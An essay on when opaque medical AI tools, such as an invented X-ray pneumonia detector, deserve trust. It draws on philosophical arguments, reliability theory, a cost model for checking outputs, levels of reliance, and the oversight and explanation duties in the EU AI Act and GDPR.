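The philosopher Alex John London argues that in medicine a demonstrated record can be enough, even without an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and they have given lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although nobody is sure why it works. London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless benefits to patients offset the lost accuracy. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) quote this conclusion in *The Virtues of Interpretable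 Medical AI* but disagree with him.

London also points to medical treatments based on explanations that turned out to be false. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would keep the cancer from returning, until clinical trials refuted that theory. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. They stopped early because more of these people were developing cancer and dying than those who didn't take the supplements. A doctor who prefers a tool because its explanations sound right could make the same kind of mistake.

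London concludes from the asthma finding that hospitals should test a model on the exact decision they want it to support and allow no other use. That is good advice, but the researchers noticed the problem by reading a rule. A test on past records would probably have missed it, because the care those patients had received hid the danger.

The comparison with drugs has other weaknesses. Lithium is the same substance in every hospital, whereas a developer can retrain a network from one month to the next. A doctor prescribing lithium can also check whether a patient resembles the trial participants in age or diagnosis. With the X-ray tool, the resemblance that matters may be in a mark in the corner of the image. And drug trials measure whether patients get better, while the developer's 95% figure measures only how often the tool's answers matched the labels.

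London could accept most of this. He wants regulators to limit each system to specified tasks and to require trials that compare it with standard care and measure patient outcomes, followed by regular audits. This standard requires much more than a good test score, and the developer's test of the invented tool would not meet it. London also says that doctors already treat many patients who differ from those in the drug trials, using judgement they cannot fully explain.

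### Whether people meet the same standard

A related argument is that critics of opaque AI demand more of it than of people. Hatherley and colleagues quote John Zerilli and his co-authors, who observe that people are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. If a radiologist may be rationalising when explaining a diagnosis, it seems unfair to insist on a faithful explanation from software.

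Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, argues that people want justification "to an extent" rather than full transparency, and that they also ask for more justification from one another when the stakes are high, as in court. He thinks people who use AI software should be able to explain the decisions they base on it, but he does not expect the software to give its reasons. Müller thinks opacity often prevents users from explaining these decisions. However, a doctor who can cite an AI tool's record on similar local patients has at least a partial justification for following it.

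A stricter standard for AI has better justifications than the quality of human self-knowledge. Hospitals have long experience of how doctors fail, such as when they are tired or the disease is rare. A colleague can question a radiologist and compare the answers with the image. Every copy of an AI tool also makes the same mistakes, whereas mistakes vary from doctor to doctor. These are reasons to test AI more thoroughly and to expect fewer errors from a widely used system. Preferring a doctor for being able to talk about the diagnosis would be a double standard if the doctor and the tool had equally good records, and their errors were equally easy to catch and equally unlikely to spread.

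### Intellectual debt

Zittrain compares using unexplained answers to borrowing, because people get the benefit now and put off understanding the answers. He accepts that this is often worthwhile, but he worries about what happens when many people do it and nobody keeps track.

Unusual inputs are part of the risk. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology altered a photograph of a cat in a way people could not see, and Google's image recognition system classified it as guacamole. The system had recognised cats reliably until then, and its performance had not revealed this weakness.

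Systems that use one another's output create a further risk. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used programs to price the same used book. One program set its price at 99.83% of the other's, and the other set its price at 127.059% of the first. Each full round therefore multiplied the prices by

$$0.9983 \times 1.27059 \approx 1.268$$

If the price started at, say, $50, it would take 44 rounds to pass $1.7 million, which was roughly the book's price when a biologist found it. Each rule made commercial sense by itself, and a person who saw both could work out what had happened. That would be much harder with two opaque networks.

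In the hypothetical clinic, the X-ray tool might mistakenly write "no pneumonia" in a patient's notes, and the language model might then read those notes and recommend treatment at home. Testing the language model on doctors' notes would not show how it handles the tool's mistakes. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten systems make 45 pairs and 50 make 1,225, not counting longer chains.

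The clinic could test the whole chain of systems without explaining any part of it, but it would first have to know that the systems are connected, and the test would go out of date whenever somebody changed one of them. An explanation may also be false, as the theory behind radical mastectomy was, so a clinic that has one may still not understand why its tool works. Zittrain proposes a public record of where unexplained answers are in use, and suggests that holders of hidden data and algorithms deposit copies for researchers to study. The clinic's equivalent would be a list of every system and person that uses the tool's output, which takes almost no effort to keep.

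### Reliable processes

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) offers a theory of why an unexplained result can deserve belief. It draws on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso makes it more likely that the next cup will be good if the machine is reliable, but is luck if the machine is unreliable. Durán and Formanek apply this view to computer simulations, arguing that a scientist is justified in believing a reliable simulation's result even if no one could follow all its steps.

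Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence for reliability. Engineers can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match observations. Researchers can check whether differently built models give the same result. They can also look at a method's record of success or failure. Finally, experts can contribute their knowledge, though Durán and Formanek consider this a weak source on its own. They add that scientists must have reasons to think the sources themselves are reliable, and admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. In practice, the clinic's chain ends with later test results and a radiologist's reading, both of which are sometimes wrong.

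The theory fits simulations better than learned systems, because there are no accepted equations to compare with a network that reads X-rays. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning, groups the evidence under technical performance, use of established science, and scrutiny by scientists and the public, and argues that performance alone is not enough. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate people convicted of or wanted for crimes from everyone else, and reached an AUC of about 0.95. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was genuine.

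Durán replies that nobody could be justified in believing that someone is a criminal on this basis, since criminality depends on laws and social conditions. (The random labels would not have exposed a shortcut either, because if the two groups' photographs had come from different sources, the network could have used that difference, and random labels would have removed it as well.) The example supports Durán's view that a clinic should ask whether an X-ray could contain the information the tool is meant to find. An X-ray plainly can contain information about pneumonia, so this requirement rules out some absurd systems but not a pneumonia detector that relies on the scanner mark.

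A system also has to be reliable where people use it. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) notes that reliability in use often falls below the accuracy measured on carefully prepared test data. Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. He describes it as successful in the United States but notes reports that IBM exaggerated its claims. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched the local doctors' best judgement.

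A harder problem is choosing the group of patients over which to measure reliability. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that a tool may beat doctors in the whole population but not in the local community or among patients with a particular disease, and that there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison. Suppose that these are the results for 1,000 patients at the invented clinic:

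| Patients | Number | Tool right | Doctors right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without chronic lung disease | 900 | 97% | 88% |
| With chronic lung disease | 100 | 77% | 88% |
| All | 1,000 | 95% | 88% |

Always following the tool gives 950 right answers, while following it only for patients without chronic lung disease gives 961. The clinic could divide its patients further, but it might have only four patients over 80 with the disease, too few to measure the tool's accuracy. There is no exact point at which to stop dividing. A workable rule is to use the narrowest medically sensible group with enough cases, and to treat smaller groups as untested if there is reason to think they differ.

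*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) says that a reliable process gives a user "defeasible reasons" to act on its outputs, meaning reasons that other facts can override. At the clinic, the tool's 95% reliability is such a reason, and a patient's chronic lung disease would override it.

### Accuracy and what happens to patients

Hatherley and colleagues argue that an interpretable medical system may sometimes serve patients better than a more accurate opaque one, because a system's effect on patients depends on what doctors do with its answers. They don't want to ban opaque systems from medicine, however. They cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people reject a program's advice even though following it would give better results. This aversion is more common among experts, people who have seen the program make a mistake, and people who find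 it opaque.

Suppose an opaque tool is right in 95% of cases, but wary doctors accept only 90% of its right answers and reject 80% of its wrong ones. Their final accuracy is 89.5%. A readable tool is right in only 92% of cases, but the doctors accept 97% of its right answers and reject 60% of its wrong ones. Their final accuracy is 94.0%, even though the tool itself is less accurate.

The example assumes that doctors make better use of a readable tool, but there is little evidence for this. Explanations added little to accuracy in the experiments described earlier, though most of those experiments did not compare an opaque model with a readable one. A clinic could also train its doctors to overcome their aversion to an opaque tool instead of buying a worse one. Hatherley and colleagues reply that developers have to design for doctors as they are, since even an unreasonable preference can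 leave a good tool unused. They also cite Rudin's argument that readable models are often no less accurate than opaque ones.

The value of accuracy also depends on the job. In one study, some pathologists wanted the software to be as accurate as possible. Others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas for them to examine, and one of them said it need not be very accurate. Patients may have different priorities. Participants in a study of citizens' juries were less inclined to put explanations ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

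Both sides have reason to want trials that measure outcomes for patients. London asks for such trials, and Hatherley and colleagues insist that accuracy cannot substitute for those outcomes. They differ mainly over what to prefer until someone runs the trials. The invented clinic has found no readable tool that is accurate enough on X-rays, so in the meantime it must decide how much checking the opaque one needs.

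### When a check is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability that the tool makes a harmful error in a given case, and $L$ the average loss from such an error. If the clinic acts on the answer unchecked, its expected loss is $pL$. A check costs $c$ and catches a share $d$ of the harmful errors, so with checking the expected cost is

$$c + (1-d)\,pL$$

Acting unchecked is cheaper when

$$p < \frac{c}{dL}$$

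Suppose a check costs €5 of a doctor's time and catches 80% of dangerous misses, and each miss costs €2,000 on average. The limit is then 5/(0.8 × 2,000), or 0.31%.

The tool made no dangerous misses on the developer's 2,000 images, so its rate of such misses is at most about 0.15%, which is below the limit. At 0.15%, acting on its output without a check costs €3 per patient, and checking costs €5.60. But that bound applies only to patients and images like those in the test. If the tool relied on the scanner mark, it would miss every case of serious pneumonia among patients whose images lack the mark. If 4% of those patients had serious pneumonia, acting without a check would cost €80 per patient, compared with €21 with a check.

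The clinic should therefore check the unfamiliar images. It should sort images by recorded facts, such as the scanner model, the patient's age and the software version, rather than by the tool's confidence. This sorting will miss any weakness in the tool that is connected with something nobody recorded.

The limit is only as accurate as the figures used to calculate it. If the average loss is €20,000 instead of €2,000, which is quite possible when patients may die, the limit falls to 0.031%. The developer's test then no longer shows that the system is within the limit, even for familiar images. Showing that would take about 9,600 images without a dangerous miss. The cost of a check should also include the harm doctors do by overruling right answers. If they overrule 1% of right answers, at an average loss of €200 each, a check costs €7 and the limit for a €2,000 loss rises to 0.44%.

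A lower $d$ raises the limit but does not make the tool safer. If the tool's influence on doctors means they catch only 30% of the errors, the limit rises to 0.83% because the clinic gets less for its €5. The clinic would do better to improve the check, for instance by having doctors record their own reading first.

The formula also assumes the clinic will use the tool. Suppose that without it, a doctor's full reading costs €15 and misses serious pneumonia in 0.5% of patients, for a total of €25 per patient including the cost of the misses. If $p$ exceeds 5%, using the tool with a check costs more than that, so the clinic should go back to having doctors read the images.

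### Four levels of reliance

The clinic doesn't have to choose one policy for everything the tool does. It can set a level for each kind of case.

| Level | When it is reasonable | At the invented clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Act unchecked | Errors do little harm or somebody will correct them soon | Choosing which X-rays a doctor reads first, if all get read the same day |
| Check samples | Errors are rare enough to pass the limit, but the rate could change | "No pneumonia" on familiar images |
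| Check every output | The error rate is above the limit or unknown, and checks catch most errors | Images from a scanner that was not in the test |
| Do not use | Even with checks, the tool is worse than working without it | X-rays of children, if the tool learned only from adults and a check takes as long as a full reading |

Sampling can be worthwhile even when checking every image is not. The clinic takes 10,000 X-rays a year, so at €15 a reading, the monthly sample of 50 images described earlier would add about €0.90 to the cost of each X-ray.

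Checking every output resembles what engineers call a human in the loop, where the system cannot finish its task without a person's approval. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives the example of security software that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard who reviews the video can see that there is no weapon, but if the same software controls an autonomous weapon, no one may have time to stop it.

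They warn that neither arrangement guarantees control. The person may not understand the system, may be too slow (as in high-frequency trading), or may defer to the machine out of habit. Wood and Rebera also treat human judgement as a limited resource. A doctor who must approve 200 routine answers a day may have little attention left for the ten that need it. This is a reason to check only a sample of familiar cases and concentrate on the unfamiliar ones.

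The right level of reliance can change even when the tool doesn't. If a nurse telephones every patient the next day, and this cuts the average loss from a miss from €2,000 to €200, the limit rises from 0.31% to 3.1%. Making errors reversible may therefore help the clinic more than making the tool explainable. Cheaper checks lower the limit. If a check costs €0.50 and the average loss is still €2,000, the limit falls to 0.031%, so the clinic should check even quite reliable answers.

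An update can change how a system handles familiar cases. Hatherley describes a doctor who enters the same information for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis may not be better, and the doctor cannot see why the system changed. Hatherley calls this update opacity. He also cites research in which people's performance with an AI system dropped sharply after an update, because what they had learned about when to rely on it no longer applied. After an update, the clinic should go back to checking every output until it has repeated its local test. If the developer updates each hospital's copy separately, a good record at another hospital is also weaker evidence that the clinic can rely on its own copy.

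Errors shared by many users call for more caution than the formula suggests. Suppose 200 clinics use the same tool, each takes 10,000 X-rays a year, and a hidden flaw harms one patient in 1,000. Each year there are ten cases at each clinic and 2,000 in total. A clinic that reads 600 random samples a year will find fewer than one case on average, and a second opinion from another clinic with the same tool will repeat the error. But if the clinics pool their samples, they should find about 120 cases a year, enough to notice a pattern. No single clinic gains much by organising this, so the job probably falls to the developer or a regulator.

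### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the makers and users of systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires makers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and describe known circumstances in which it may cause harm. Article 14 requires makers to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to defer to it, override its output and stop it. Neither article requires an interpretable model or a doctor's check of every answer.

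These duties are not yet in force. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Act as first adopted included medical devices, such as the X-ray tool, in this second group.

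Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a listed high-risk system. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's part in the decision and the decision's main elements, even if a person made the final decision. The list includes triage of emergency patients but not medical devices in general, so a patient at the clinic probably could not use this right to question the X-ray tool. The article was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk systems have been postponed, so people may not be able to rely on it in practice before December 2027.

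The General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions about them. Scholars long disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the regulation uses that phrase only in its non-binding preamble. The EU Court of Justice largely settled the question on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet.

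The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into the result. The company could not satisfy this by handing over a complex formula, but it might do so by telling her how far different data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation). If the company claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to show the information to the authority or court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

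The explanation must describe what was actually done, so a plausible but inaccurate one should fail the court's test, though the person receiving it could rarely tell. The right to an explanation covers decisions made solely by automated means. In an earlier case about credit scores, C-634/21, the court held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A clinic whose doctors sign whatever the tool reports therefore cannot assume that their signatures exempt its decisions from the rule.
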